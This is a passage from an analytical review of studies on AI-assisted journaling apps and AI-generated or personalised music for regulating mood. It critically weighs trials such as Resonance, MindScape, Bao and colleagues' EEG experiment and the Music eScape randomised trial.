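The study had no control group, so none of these changes can be credited to the app. Students' moods change during a term anyway, and a minute of deep breathing every evening may be calming regardless of which question follows. 55% of students reported no changes in their daily habits, 30% reported slight changes and 15% moderate ones. The paper's discussion section wrongly gives 55% as the share who reported moderate changes.

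*Not All Nudges Land* (Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal, 2026), a later analysis of 369 entries, used the phone data to compare students' behaviour in the three days before and after each entry. The relevant behaviour improved in 45.8% of cases. Walking went up 58% of the time, but in-person conversations at places to eat went up only 22% of the time and visits to fraternity or sorority houses 15%. Mehjabin and colleagues conclude that behaviour involving other people is hard to change through a journal.

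The figures don't clearly show this, though it is plausible, since you can go for a walk alone but can't have lunch with a friend who is busy. If journaling had no effect, a behaviour that varies from day to day would go up about half the time, which is close to the overall rate. A rare behaviour would often be absent both before and after, which the analysis counts as no improvement. That could explain the low figures for fraternity visits and for cycling, which improved in only 12.5% of cases even though people can do it alone.

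The questions probably did change what students wrote about. Entries answering personalised questions contained more words about thinking and about other people, while those answering the open question had more emotional words and a more positive tone. One student found it easier to decide what to write with a prompt but added, "I don't know if I access my feelings in the same way". In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues ask whether AI journals shape people's understanding of themselves as well as supporting it. For example, a journal that asks about phone use every other evening may lead its user to see a bad week as a week of too much phone use.

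### What writing does without AI

The students might have improved just as much by writing in a notebook, without AI. Researchers have tested writing on its own for decades, mostly as *expressive writing*, in which people write about an upsetting experience without worrying about grammar or spelling, for example for 20 minutes on three consecutive days. In the randomised trials, a comparison group usually writes about something neutral.

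Simply Psychology's *Expressive Writing for Anxiety, Depression, & Stress* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis that combined the results of 31 randomised trials with 4,012 people who were healthy or had mild symptoms. On average, expressive writing reduced depression, anxiety and stress by a small but statistically significant amount. All the trials included at least one follow-up.

Even this may be a little optimistic for depression. *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) combined 39 randomised trials in physically healthy adults. According to the summary in *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment*, it found no significant long-term effect on depressive symptoms, although more sessions and more specific topics produced larger effects. An AI journal could encourage both by reminding people to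 write and asking them about specific topics.

Results also vary with the group and the symptom. In *The durability of beneficial health effects associated with expressive writing* (2009), researchers randomly assigned 68 first-year university students to expressive or neutral writing. Two months later, the expressive group was less depressed. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, a review of studies of medical staff, found more consistent improvements in depression and trauma symptoms than in anxiety.

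Expressive writing can also make people feel worse at first. According to *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience*, some researchers have found more negative and less positive mood immediately after writing, though others have found benefits later. One NoRe student described a similar drop in mood, which her song relieved. A tool that prevented this drop would make journaling more pleasant, but it's unclear whether it would preserve the benefit.

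These trials are only a rough baseline for AI journals, because the writing is different. MindScape entries averaged about 44 words, far fewer than most people write in 20 minutes, and many were about routine behaviour rather than anything upsetting. Such short entries could have an even smaller effect. A better baseline is a group using the same journal with the AI switched off.

### Resonance: from good memories to plans

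Zulfikar, Chiaravalloti and colleagues (2025) included such a group in their study of Resonance, which they developed at the MIT Media Lab. Resonance uses people's good memories to suggest things they might enjoy in future. In the paper's example, a user writes about a camping trip and a grandfather's telescope. Several days later, the user writes about watching a space documentary with a partner, and Resonance suggests a stargazing picnic for the two of them.

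New users of Resonance start by recording five memories, on topics such as travel and family traditions, for the software to draw on. Each day after that, they describe a meaningful event from the past 24 hours. Resonance finds the five stored memories closest in meaning to the new one. GPT-4 picks a pleasant emotion that suits the situation and writes a two-sentence suggestion meant to produce it. The suggestion quotes relevant good memories and must differ from all earlier suggestions. The user spends 30 seconds imagining carrying it out and describes the scene. This combines savouring the past with looking forward to something.

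People in the trial were randomly assigned to Resonance or to the same journal without the suggestions and the imagining. Of the 71 people who started, 55 completed the two weeks and were included in the analysis, 28 with Resonance and 27 in the comparison group. The main outcome was the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about depression symptoms over the past two weeks, scored from 0 to 24.

Both groups began with an average score of 6.11, which counts as mild symptoms. The Resonance group's average fell to 4.96, while the journaling group's stayed almost the same at 6.14. The changes differ by about 1.2 points, roughly what we would see if each Resonance user reported being bothered one step less often by one of the eight symptoms, such as poor sleep. If the effect is real, it is small but worthwhile for a few minutes a day.

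Zulfikar and colleagues report that the fall in scores was statistically significant in the Resonance group but that the change in the journaling group was not. That doesn't establish that the groups differed from each other, because one result can be just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside it. Individual scores typically lay four or five points from the average. With fewer than 30 people per group, a difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance unless most people's scores were very stable over the two weeks.

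Immediate mood, however, improved more with journaling alone than with Resonance. Users rated how positive they felt, from 1 to 5, before and after each session. The average rose from 3.30 to 3.44 with journaling alone, a significant increase, but only from 3.12 to 3.17 with Resonance, which was not significant. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that Resonance increased daily positive mood, "particularly" when users thought they would act on the suggestion. Users did gain more on days when they thought so, but they may have found the suggestion more appealing because they were already having a good day.

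Zulfikar and colleagues compare this pattern to expressive writing, where people may feel worse at first and better later. The comparison is not very convincing, because the dip in expressive writing comes from confronting painful experiences, and both groups in this trial wrote about the same kinds of events. Users' comments suggest a simpler reason, that being told what to do at the end of the day can be mildly annoying even if the advice is good. One user called the suggestions "too bossy-sounding", and another said that Resonance proposed far too much celebration for a small success.

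If Resonance does reduce depression, the most likely reason is that people did more enjoyable things. Behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression, works by helping people plan and carry out rewarding activities. But the researchers asked users only how likely they were to follow each suggestion, not whether they followed it. Answers were spread almost evenly from "not at all" to "extremely".

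One user found the suggestions much better for good memories than for bad ones. NoRe was also weaker on unpleasant entries. This may be a general problem for AI journals, because a suggestion can easily build on a nice evening with a partner but can sound glib after a humiliating meeting.

### What the AI adds

| | SoulNote | MindScape | Resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Length of use | 3 weeks, 12 sessions | 6 weeks, then 2 with an open question | 2 weeks, daily |
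| Comparison group | None in the three-week study | None | Same journal without AI |
| Main outcomes | Interviews, conversations, satisfaction ratings | Questionnaires on mood, relationships and other aspects of wellbeing | Depression score (PHQ-8), mood before and after each session |
| Main result | Reports of more insight and openness | Better mood on some measures, worse relationship scores | Depression score down by 1.2 points more than with journaling alone |

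Only Resonance was tested against a control group, and its study was the shortest, at two weeks. We therefore have no good estimate of what a month or two of AI-assisted journaling does for wellbeing. The best estimate for two weeks is Resonance's 1.2-point benefit over journaling alone, which seems to have done nothing for depression.

Even those points may not come from AI. Resonance users received suggestions, spent extra time imagining pleasant scenes and had a more interesting journal to come back to. A printed list of activities, with instructions to imagine one each evening, might have worked just as well. Zulfikar and colleagues considered comparing Resonance with fixed suggestions but decided against it, because suggestions unrelated to the entry could have introduced variation of their own. But the study would need to measure that variation, since fitting the suggestion to the person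 is the part that requires a language model.

MindScape's last two weeks came closer to testing this, because an open question replaced the personalised ones while everything else stayed the same. Students wrote about 4.4 entries a week with personalised questions and 3.6 with the open one. The drop could be due to the duller question or to fatigue, since every student got the open question last. The surveys don't help, because responses fell from an average of 15 students a week in the first six weeks to six in week 7 and three in week 8. The study should have given half of the students the open question first, to help separate its effect from fatigue.

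SoulNote's questions became predictable after about six sessions, and MindScape's users also complained of repetition. A one-week study would probably have missed this problem. Newer language models can vary their questions more, but some of the repetition comes from SoulNote's design, which has to collect the same information for every song. If people lose interest and abandon a journal after a month, it can't help them for long, but it is also unlikely to make them dependent.

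## Does AI-generated music change mood more than other music?

As with AI-assisted journals, when a generated song makes someone feel better, it is hard to tell whether the AI made the difference. The woman whose manager criticised her might have calmed down just as well with a song she already loved, or without any music. Researchers could test this by making people sad, playing them either AI-generated or human-composed music, and comparing how they feel afterwards, but few have done so. Bao, Lyu and colleagues (2025) came closest in *How Generative Music Affects the ISO Principle-Based Emotion-Focused Therapy*, which also tested an old rule from music therapy.

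### The iso principle

Under this rule, called the *iso principle*, a therapist matches the listener's mood first and then moves step by step towards the desired one. The woman might begin with tense, angry music, go on to something steadier and end with a piece quiet enough to fall asleep to. NoRe's "maintain" setting applies only the first half of the rule, matching the mood and staying there.

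*A scoping review of music-based digital therapeutics for stress, anxiety, and depression* traces the principle to the hospital care of Second World War veterans. According to Starcke, Mayr and von Georgi (2021), in *Emotion Modulation through Music after Sadness Induction*, therapists in the 1950s mainly matched the tempo of the music to the patient's "mental tempo", and from the 1970s they paid more attention to emotion. Starcke and colleagues add that no empirically based theory yet explains why the shift in mood should happen.

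Starcke and colleagues tested the iso principle on 107 healthy adults. Everyone watched a three-minute film scene in which a boxer dies and his young son tries to wake him. They then heard two classical pieces of about 90 seconds each, in one of four sequences: sad then happy, happy then happy, sad then sad, or happy then sad. The sad-then-happy group, which followed the iso principle, ended up in the best mood. On a nine-point scale, its valence was 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than that of the two groups whose last piece was sad.

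However, it was not significantly higher than in the group that heard two happy pieces. The experiment therefore shows that ending on happy music is better than ending on sad music, but not that starting with sad music helps. The scoping review incorrectly reports that a sad piece followed by a happy one relieved sadness better than two happy pieces.

A trial with hospital patients was also discouraging. *Music Therapy for Patients Who Have Undergone Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplant* compared playlists that moved gradually from anxious to relaxed music with unstructured playlists that patients had designed to relax or energise themselves. Mood improved in both groups straight after listening, but at the one-month follow-up it had improved slightly more with the unstructured playlists.

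### Eighteen listeners and six sequences

Bao and colleagues recruited 22 people in their twenties, used the first four for a trial run and analysed data from the other 18. Each listener wore a cap that recorded brain activity (EEG) and completed six rounds. In each round, they rested for two minutes, watched a sad film clip of one or two minutes and then listened to three one-minute piano pieces. They rated their valence and arousal before and after the clip and after each piece.

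The music came from the AI generators Udio, Suno and Stable Audio in three of the six rounds, and from human composers in the other three. The pieces followed the iso order (sad, neutral, happy), the reverse order or a random one. The table shows how much valence rose on average between the end of the film and the end of the third piece.

| Order of the pieces | AI-generated | Human-composed |
|---|---|---|
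| Iso (sad, neutral, happy) | 3.11 | 2.40 |
| Reverse (happy, neutral, sad) | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| Random | 3.88 | 3.10 |

Random order did at least as well as the iso order with both kinds of music. Bao and colleagues found no significant effect of order on valence, but they still conclude that music works better in the iso order because it raised arousal more. The iso order probably raised arousal more because it ends with a happy piece, while the reverse order ends with a sad one. Higher arousal may help someone who is sad and listless, but not someone who is angry and wants to sleep.

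The AI-generated music produced larger gains in every row, by 0.4 to 0.8 points, but the researchers chose the two sets of music differently. For the AI music, they had 115 other people rank a larger set of pieces by the emotions they felt, then kept those that best produced each intended emotion. They drew the sad and happy human pieces at random from EMOPIA, a dataset of 387 piano pieces, and took the neutral ones from psychotherapists' recommendations. The experiment therefore compared the best of the AI music with ordinary human music. If the 115 listeners had also picked the human pieces, the gap might have disappeared or reversed.

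It is also unclear how much of any gain came from music, because all six conditions included music. Valence rose by an average of 2.9 points across the six conditions, and 2.6 of those points came during the first minute, whether the first piece was sad or happy. Music may work that fast, but sadness about a short film clip also fades quickly once the clip is over. A seventh condition with three minutes of silence would have shown how quickly it fades without music.

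The gains are hard to compare for two further reasons. The film lowered valence by only 2.0 points before the AI music in iso order, but by 3.2 points before the human music in the same order, so the listeners had different amounts to recover from. Bao and colleagues also removed 18 sessions because the film had not worked as intended or the ratings were extreme, and they seem to have removed more from some groups than from others. If listeners gave whole-number ratings, an average of exactly 3.10 could come from ten people but not from 18.

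### Sad music by people and by AI

The first piece in each sequence is the most informative, because everyone heard it straight after the film. Valence rose more with AI music than with human music when that piece was happy (4.0 points versus 2.5), but less when it was sad (1.0 versus 2.6).

One explanation is that the human "sad" pieces were not very sad. Bao and colleagues measured the brightness of the sound, which tends to be lower in sad music. The human sad pieces were as bright as the human happy ones and more than twice as bright as the AI sad ones. The selection could explain this, because the researchers had chosen the AI pieces for making people feel the intended emotion. If so, the sad AI music made listeners sad as intended, and they stayed sadder as a result. A generator that gets better at matching a bad mood would then not necessarily get better at relieving it.

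Bao and colleagues found that the AI pieces scored higher for rhythmic complexity than the other music in all three moods, for example 0.74 against 0.36 for the sad pieces. This is evidence against their suggestion that AI music lifts mood because its rhythms are simple and predictable.

### Calm music and lively music

The MIT Media Lab study *Exploring Listeners' Perceptions of AI-Generated and Human-Composed Music for Functional Emotional Applications* (Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, 2025) avoided the selection problem but has others. Suno and a professional producer made music from the same two briefs, one for a calming instrumental and the other for an upbeat instrumental. Suno's pieces came from a single round of generation and were not edited. In September 2024, 152 people listened online to all four one-minute pieces and rated how strongly they felt emotions such as "relaxed, peaceful"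 and "energetic, lively". They also said which piece in each pair they preferred and which better conveyed the intended mood.

The summary of the 2025 paper reports no significant differences in emotional response, but a preference for the AI music. Neither statement shows that the results differed between the calm and upbeat pieces. In the calm pair, 92 people preferred the AI piece and 49 the human one, while 69 chose each as better at conveying calm. In the upbeat pair, 83 preferred the human piece and 64 the AI one, and 110 thought the human piece conveyed the mood better, compared with 34 for the AI piece. Listeners who had seen correct labels or no labels also felt significantly more "energetic, lively" after the human upbeat piece. The later version of the paper, *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2026), gives this result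 more prominence and omits the statement about no differences from its summary.

The study used only one piece of each type, so these results could mean that the producer wrote a particularly good upbeat track. The human pieces came from Myndstream, a wellness music company that employed Ray Chaudhuri at the time, so Lecamwasam collected and analysed the data independently. The researchers also did not make anyone sad before playing the music. Anxiety scores fell in 74 people, rose in 50 and stayed the same in 28, but everyone had heard both kinds of music, so these changes cannot be attributed to either kind.

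*A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music* (Qi, Song and Yu, 2026) found a similar weakness in high-energy music. The researchers asked Suno for orchestral pieces that expressed rage, ecstasy, terror or grief and mixed them with works by human composers, such as Vivaldi's *Spring* and the score of *Psycho*. For each group of pieces, 283 students in China chose one of eight emotions. The table shows how often they chose the intended one.

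| Intended emotion | Suno | Human composers |
|---|---|---|
| Rage | 53.0% | 78.4% |
| Ecstasy | 42.1% | 63.6% |
| Terror | 46.6% | 63.6% |
| Grief | 88.0% | 92.2% |

The difference for grief was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. This suggests that someone who asks a song generator for a sad song after a bad day will usually get one, but someone who asks for an angry song may not. When asked about intensity, 25.8% of listeners described Suno's ecstatic music as merely serene, compared with 1.4% for the human music.

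The comparison was hard for Suno because the human pieces included famous works long valued for their expressiveness. However, the researchers chose the 16 best of 80 generated pieces, and in a pre-test at least 80% of 30 similar students recognised the intended emotion in each one. Strangely, recognition then fell to around half for three of the four emotions. The test also used version 3 of Suno, which is several versions old, and measured only which emotion people heard in the music. Recognising an emotion in music doesn't necessarily change the listener's own mood.

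Other researchers have found AI music more arousing than human-composed music. In *Emotional impact of AI-generated vs. human-composed music in audiovisual media*, Fišer, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025) showed 88 people short videos with either human film music or one of two AI soundtracks. Valence was almost the same in all three groups (5.44 with human music, 5.39 and 5.48 with AI music, on a nine-point scale), but arousal was higher with AI music (5.40 and 5.56) than with human music (4.93). The videos probably determined much of the valence. The AI music sounded less familiar, which could explain the higher arousal, since people tend to pay more attention to what they don't recognise.

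The evidence on lively music is therefore contradictory, but the results for calm music agree better. *The application of AI-assisted music therapy tools in mental health interventions*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that relaxation music from an older composing program, Melomics, relaxed people about as much as human-composed music. People who want to relax probably lose little by using generated music, but there is no good evidence that it works better.

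### Believing in the music

Expectancy effects could bias these results in either direction. Some listeners may expect a lot from a song that an AI system composed for them, while others may expect little because they think a machine cannot mean anything by a song.

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri tested the effect of beliefs about who composed the music by varying the labels. One group saw correct labels, another saw them swapped, and a third saw none and had to guess. For the calm pieces, 21 people who saw correct labels preferred the AI piece and 22 the human one. With swapped labels, 36 people preferred the AI piece, which they thought a person had composed, and 12 preferred the human one. In the group without labels, 32 of the 34 people who preferred the AI piece thought a person had composed it.

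The overall preference for AI music therefore came largely from people who did not know they were choosing it. People who give an AI a diary entry and ask for a song know that the music is AI-generated, so the group with correct labels is the best guide to their situation. That group showed no preference for AI music. The labels had less influence on which piece people thought conveyed the mood better. In all three groups, people chose the human pieces between 53% and 63% of the time, and the differences were not significant.

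Listeners' attitudes to AI may matter as well as labels. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) played only AI-generated music to 178 people. They told one group that the music was by AI, another that it came from film soundtracks, and a third that it was a mixture of AI and human music. A listener's general attitude to AI was the best predictor of how much they liked the music and how strongly they felt emotions while listening. But the researchers asked about attitudes after the listening, so some people may have warmed to AI because they had just enjoyed its music. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found no link between opinions about AI in music and preference for the AI pieces.

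Earlier experiments that Stammer and colleagues summarise also had mixed results. In one, listeners rated identical piano performances more highly when they thought the pianist was human. In another, an AI label made people like classical music less but made no difference to electronic music, perhaps because they expect electronic music to sound artificial. The experiments in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?* (2026) suggest that attributing music to AI can also make listeners less likely to find a story in it. This could matter for songs about one's own life, and it fits the complaint of the NoRe students who had trouble connecting with music that had no human intention behind it.

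Most of this research is about how much people like a piece or what they feel while listening to it. It doesn't show whether expectations change how much a song helps someone who is already upset. Researchers could test this by making people sad, playing them all the same generated song and telling half of them that a musician wrote it. They should also ask people beforehand how much they expect the song to help. Bao and colleagues hid the purpose of their experiment from listeners, which probably reduced the effects of expectations, but they did not measure those effects.

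### Four questions about "AI music"

The most thorough overview of this research is *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions* (Jin, 2026), a critical review. It covers 21 studies with at least 1,005 participants, about half of whom were in a single study. Only three of the 21 studies used a machine-learning model to compose new music. In most of the others, software selected existing recordings, changed the tempo or volume of existing pieces, or turned brain signals into notes by a fixed rule. So most of the evidence behind claims that "AI music" reduces stress is about technology other than music generators like Suno.

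Half of the studies that reported a sample size had 22 participants or fewer. None of the researchers measured participants' expectations, and no other group has replicated any specific finding. Using GRADE, a standard system for judging medical evidence, Jin rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome, from brain activity to mood. Only eight studies had a comparison that could separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of listening to music. To show what these eight can establish, Jin distinguishes four questions that researchers often treat as one.

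Larger reviews of ordinary music have found that it affects mood. Studies that compare AI music with silence or white noise can only confirm this effect. They can't show whether AI music changes mood more than other music does.

Jin found one study that adequately tests whether music fitted to the individual works better than fixed music. Researchers made 70 healthy adults anxious twice and gave them music derived from their own brain activity, music they had chosen themselves, or silence. Only the group given the brain-based music became less anxious the second time. This is a strong comparison, because people's favourite music already suits them well. But the brain-based music was also newly generated, so the benefit could have come from that rather than from the personal fit. A study of nostalgic songs is less informative, because it compared the songs that software ranked as most nostalgic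 for each listener with those it ranked as least nostalgic. This shows that the software can avoid a bad choice, but not that its choices work better than songs that already suit the listener.

**Does it help if the music adapts while the person listens?** Four of the eight studies test this, including those with the best designs. In one, ten people heard classical music covered by white noise, which grew quieter as their alpha waves, a type of brain activity, grew stronger. For comparison, the noise sometimes followed a random signal instead. Alpha waves were stronger when the noise responded to the listener. The design is good because the music and the participants' expectations were the same in both conditions, but stronger alpha waves don't necessarily mean a better mood.

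*Applying Meta-Learning and Iso Principle for Development of EEG-Based Emotion Induction System* comes closer to measuring mood. Its system estimates the listener's emotion from EEG and keeps adjusting a music generator to lead them towards a target emotion. With 20 people, it worked better than the same generator without the adjustments. However, the objective outcome Jin lists for this study is emotion predicted from EEG, the same kind of reading that steered the music. An ordinary generated song does not adapt once it is finished, so even convincing evidence that these adjustments work would have little bearing on NoRe or Suno.

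The evidence on whether a generated song improves a bad mood more than an existing one is poor, and neither of the two studies described here tested it. In one study, 75 tired students heard music converted from brain activity recorded during gaming, music converted from resting brain activity, ordinary music, or nothing. All three kinds of music reduced fatigue, and the gaming version reduced it most. In the other, people in a driving simulator remembered their route better with AI-generated music that adapted to the road than with fixed music or silence. That music was both generated and adaptive, so it is unclear which feature helped.

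All eight studies favoured AI-generated music, but their samples were so small that we would expect a few to miss even a real effect. The agreement between them may mean that some unsuccessful studies were never published.

One person did all the screening and data extraction for the review, which Jin acknowledges makes missed studies more likely. The 21 studies do not include the experiment by Bao and colleagues, which appears to meet the criteria because it measured brain activity and compared AI-generated with human-composed music. Including it would not have made the evidence much more certain.

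Jin also excluded studies that relied on self-report alone, because participants who expect AI music to help may say that it did. This precaution is reasonable, but it excludes studies such as the one by Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri, and measuring mood usually requires asking people how they feel. If a listener's alpha waves increase but she feels no better, she has gained nothing she would notice. Objective measures also don't fully remove the influence of expectations, because expectations can affect the brain and body too.

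Jin proposes a trial that would separate most of these effects. It would randomly assign participants to music personalised for them by a human expert, music generated or selected for them by an algorithm, or fixed music that suited their taste. The three kinds would be equally long, familiar, new and emotional. The researchers would record exactly what they told participants and measure what participants expected. To be useful to people who manage their moods at home, the trial would also need a group without music and a follow-up weeks later. None of the 21 studies checked whether benefits lasted beyond the period just after the intervention.

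## A randomised trial of playlists planned to shift mood: Music eScape

An older trial has the follow-up that studies of AI-generated music lack. Hides, Dingle and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy and Outcomes of a Music-Based Emotion Regulation Mobile App*, gave distressed young Australians an app called Music eScape and tracked their wellbeing for six months. The app uses only songs the user already has, and plans playlists to move them from their present mood to the one they want. Tools like NoRe share its underlying idea, that personal music aimed at a chosen mood helps people who are struggling. The trial tested this idea with a randomly assigned comparison group, and after a month the people with the app were doing no better than those without it.

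### Drawing a mood journey

Music eScape first scans the user's music library. It uses a music data program called The Echo Nest to estimate the valence and arousal of each song, then places the song on a map with those two axes. The edge of the map has eight labels: aggressive, excited, happy, chilled, peaceful, bored, depressed and stressed. Users can see at a glance whether most of their music is gloomy.

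Suppose a bored student wants to feel happy. She draws a line on the map from "bored" to "happy" and picks the shortest playlist, which is 15 minutes, or about four songs. To use invented numbers, say both axes run from 0 to 10, with "bored" at 3 for valence and 1 for arousal, and "happy" at 9 and 7. Four evenly spaced songs would have valence and arousal of 3 and 1, 5 and 3, 7 and 5, and 9 and 7. The first song is slow and slightly dreary, and each later song is a little more cheerful and lively, as the iso principle recommends. At the end, she reflects on her mood and rates how well the playlist worked.

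She could also draw a curve through "peaceful" and "chilled", so that the music became pleasant before it became lively. Hides and colleagues don't report which routes people drew. The app also let users maintain or intensify a bad mood.

Going from bored to happy is probably one of the easier mood shifts to make with music. Hides and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents reported that music improved their mood most clearly when they were happy or bored, rather than angry or sad.

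### A month with the app and a month without

The trial included 169 people aged 16 to 25 with at least mild distress on the Kessler 10, a questionnaire that covers the past month and is scored from 10 to 50. The researchers randomly assigned 85 of them to get the app immediately and the other 84 to wait a month. The advertisements mentioned a mood app but not music, because the researchers didn't want to attract only music lovers.

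Participants were keen listeners who played music for an average of 2.6 hours a day, and the waiting group could continue to do so. The trial therefore compared planned listening plus ordinary listening with ordinary listening alone.

| Average score | Start | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, immediate access | 27.5 | 23.0 | 22.5 | 22.7 |
| Distress, one-month wait | 28.3 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 22.5 |
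| Wellbeing, immediate access | 52.5 | 55.9 | 55.3 | 59.9 |
| Wellbeing, one-month wait | 50.6 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |

In the first month, distress fell by 4.5 points with the app and by 4.1 without it. Wellbeing rose by 3.3 points with the app and 1.7 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The main outcome was a set of six difficulties with emotion regulation, such as not knowing what one feels or losing control of one's impulses. The groups didn't differ significantly on any of them, and the waiting group improved slightly more on five of the six.

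Answering detailed questions about their emotions may have helped both groups. The waiting group's results suggest that the playlists did not cause the whole fall in distress.

The later results lack this comparison because both groups had the app by then. At six months, both were less distressed and had better wellbeing and fewer difficulties with emotion regulation. But the waiting group's distress had fallen by 4.1 points before they got the app, and it fell by only another 1.7 in the following five months. The gap in wellbeing between the groups at six months was promising but not significant either, and the only difference between them was that one had had the app for six months and the other for five.

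### Two playlists each

Most participants barely used the app. Twelve never downloaded it, 34 downloaded it but never used it, and 31 ran into technical faults. Of those who downloaded it, 41% made no playlists. The median was two playlists, and the most active user made 71.

Yet users rated the app's quality at 3.8 out of 5 and typically said they would use it between 10 and 50 times. This is a good reason to be careful with the high ratings for NoRe and other new tools, since people can sincerely like an app, expect to use it often and then forget about it.

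Hides and colleagues say two playlists are enough to learn how to manage a mood with music, but they also suggest that a month may have been too short for people to get an adequate dose. The second suggestion is more convincing, since half an hour or so of planned music probably wouldn't make a noticeable difference in a month when people listened to dozens of hours of other music.

### Healthy and unhealthy uses of music

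At the start, participants also filled in the Healthy-Unhealthy Music Scale, which measures what people get out of music. Saarikallio, Gold and McFerran built it to detect uses of music that go with a risk of depression in young people (*Development and validation of the Healthy-Unhealthy Music Scale*, 2015). People rate its 13 statements from "never" to "always". Five are about healthy uses, such as "Music gives me the energy to get going". The other eight are about unhealthy uses, and include "When I listen to music I get stuck in bad memories" and statements about hiding from people or the real world.

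Listening to sad music doesn't in itself count as unhealthy on the scale. Saarikallio and colleagues emphasised outcomes because earlier research had linked depression to feeling worse after listening, not to choosing music to match a mood.

Among 211 Australian pupils aged 13 to 15, unhealthy music use had a correlation of 0.67 with distress and depressive symptoms and −0.48 with wellbeing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. These are strong relationships, but they don't show that music causes depression. A depressed person may get stuck in bad memories whatever is playing. The researchers had also chosen the statements partly for their correlation with depression in an earlier group.

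Pupils who scored higher on the healthy half of the scale had no better overall wellbeing and were slightly more depressed. Saarikallio and colleagues suggest that young people prone to depression need more help with their feelings and sometimes use music well to get it. They recommend following up a high unhealthy score with a proper screening for depression and suicide risk, rather than treating it as a diagnosis.

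In their earlier interviews, depressed adolescents were reluctant to admit that music had failed to make them feel better, and typically recognised it only when they were recovering. When a tool asks users whether a song helped, the people most at risk from unhelpful listening may therefore be among the last to report that it didn't.

In the Music eScape trial, people with above-average unhealthy music use improved more than others on three of the six difficulties. On a scale from 3 to 15, for example, their problems with impulse control fell by 1.3 points in the first month, compared with 0.1 points for everyone else. Hides and colleagues conclude that targeting unhealthy music use may improve emotion regulation, and that some people may have used the app to stay in a bad mood.

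Neither conclusion follows from this result. The analysis combined both groups, and half of these people did not have the app during that month, so it can't show who benefited from the playlists. Unhealthy listeners probably started with more difficulties and so had more room to improve. If many of them had been using the app to stay miserable, we would expect them to improve less than others, not more.

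### Why the app made no difference

The trial could easily have missed a small benefit. With about 80 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation is the typical distance of individual scores from the average), which is nearly three points on the distress scale. Hides and colleagues cite a review that found an average benefit of only 0.13 standard deviations for digital health programmes for young people. Detecting that would take roughly 900 people per group. But the small sample doesn't explain why the waiting group did slightly better on most of the emotion regulation scores.

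The short wait alone is a weaker explanation. Hides and colleagues describe Tuned In, a group programme in which people use music to practise recognising and managing emotions. Among 51 mildly depressed first-year students, four sessions improved emotion regulation compared with a four-week wait. A month and a modest sample can therefore be enough to find an effect, at least when people attend guided sessions.

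Low use probably matters more. If only about half of a group makes any playlists, averaging over the whole group roughly halves any benefit to those who did. People who used the app more did not improve more, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because few people used it much and those who did may have been struggling the most that month.

It is also quite possible that planned playlists add nothing for people like these participants. At the start, 88% already considered themselves at least moderately successful at changing their mood with music, and many may have been choosing songs to shift their mood in the same way without drawing a plan first.

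Generated music would avoid some of these problems. The student going from bored to happy needs a song for each step, and if her library has nothing between dreary and ecstatic, her playlist will have a gap. A generator can fill it, although Hides and colleagues point out that a streaming service can too. She would also have no memories attached to a newly generated song. The Echo Nest might class a song as happy when it reminds her of a breakup, which is a particular problem for people who get stuck in bad memories. Typing a sentence is also easier than scanning a library and drawing a route, so people might do it more often.

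But a generator can't help much if its users already manage their moods well with the music they have. They may also lose interest in it just as quickly once the novelty is gone.

### Later trials of music that steers mood

Garrido, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2025) tested MoodyTunes, a similar Australian app that works with Spotify. It prompts users to record how songs affect them, builds "feel better" playlists and teaches them to question negative thoughts. After four weeks, the 70 people aged 13 to 25 who completed the study were less anxious and stressed, but their depression and confidence in coping had not changed significantly. The study had no control group. Stress fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, whereas distress in the Music eScape waiting group fell by about 0.6 standard deviations without an app. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires and participants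 differed, but it gives little reason to credit MoodyTunes with the improvement.

The clearest positive result comes from a single session. In *Investigating the dose-response relationship between music and anxiety reduction*, Mullen, Peng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 144 people taking medication for anxiety to 12, 24 or 36 minutes of music or to 24 minutes of pink noise, a steady hiss. The listeners rated how pleasant their mood was and how energised they felt, and a recommendation system chose one of 25 playlists to lead them towards a better state. Anxious thoughts fell by 5.8 points with 24 minutes of music and by 2.8 with noise. Unpleasant feelings fell most after 36 minutes of music.

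This is good evidence that the sessions reduced anxiety more than noise did, but not that steering helped, because nobody heard music chosen without regard to their mood. The noise may also have been a poor comparison. In a pilot, half of the people given 36 minutes of it did not stick with it, and one reported nausea and dizziness. The music also contained pulsing tones intended to influence brain activity, which may have had their own effects. LUCID, a company some of the researchers belong to, supplied the music, which was composed rather than generated by AI.

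Jin reviews a much longer trial, in which 500 university students in China received either music that software selected and adjusted for them or a non-personalised alternative for 12 weeks. The software chose existing music rather than composing it. Stress fell 25% more with the personalised version. That could mean a fall of 5 points instead of 4, or of 10 instead of 8, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much the students benefited. Jin also notes that the programme had several components, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of personalisation from that of greater engagement.

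Evidence on generated music is still limited to short experiments. In *Context-AI Tunes* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 26 people tried music generated to suit their surroundings and current stress level, in a busy place and in a quiet library. It reduced stress more than manually chosen music did. Manually chosen music is a more relevant comparison than noise, but the result concerns stress in the moment, and some of the relief may have come from not having to choose.

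In *AI-driven music intervention based on five-tone theory for anxiety*, researchers used wristband sensors to adjust generated music every 30 seconds. The average anxiety score of 40 students fell from 18.2 to 11.5 after one 20-minute session. The study had no control group, and its anxiety scale includes symptoms such as insomnia, which cannot improve in 20 minutes. At least some of the fall therefore probably reflects a change in how the students answered.

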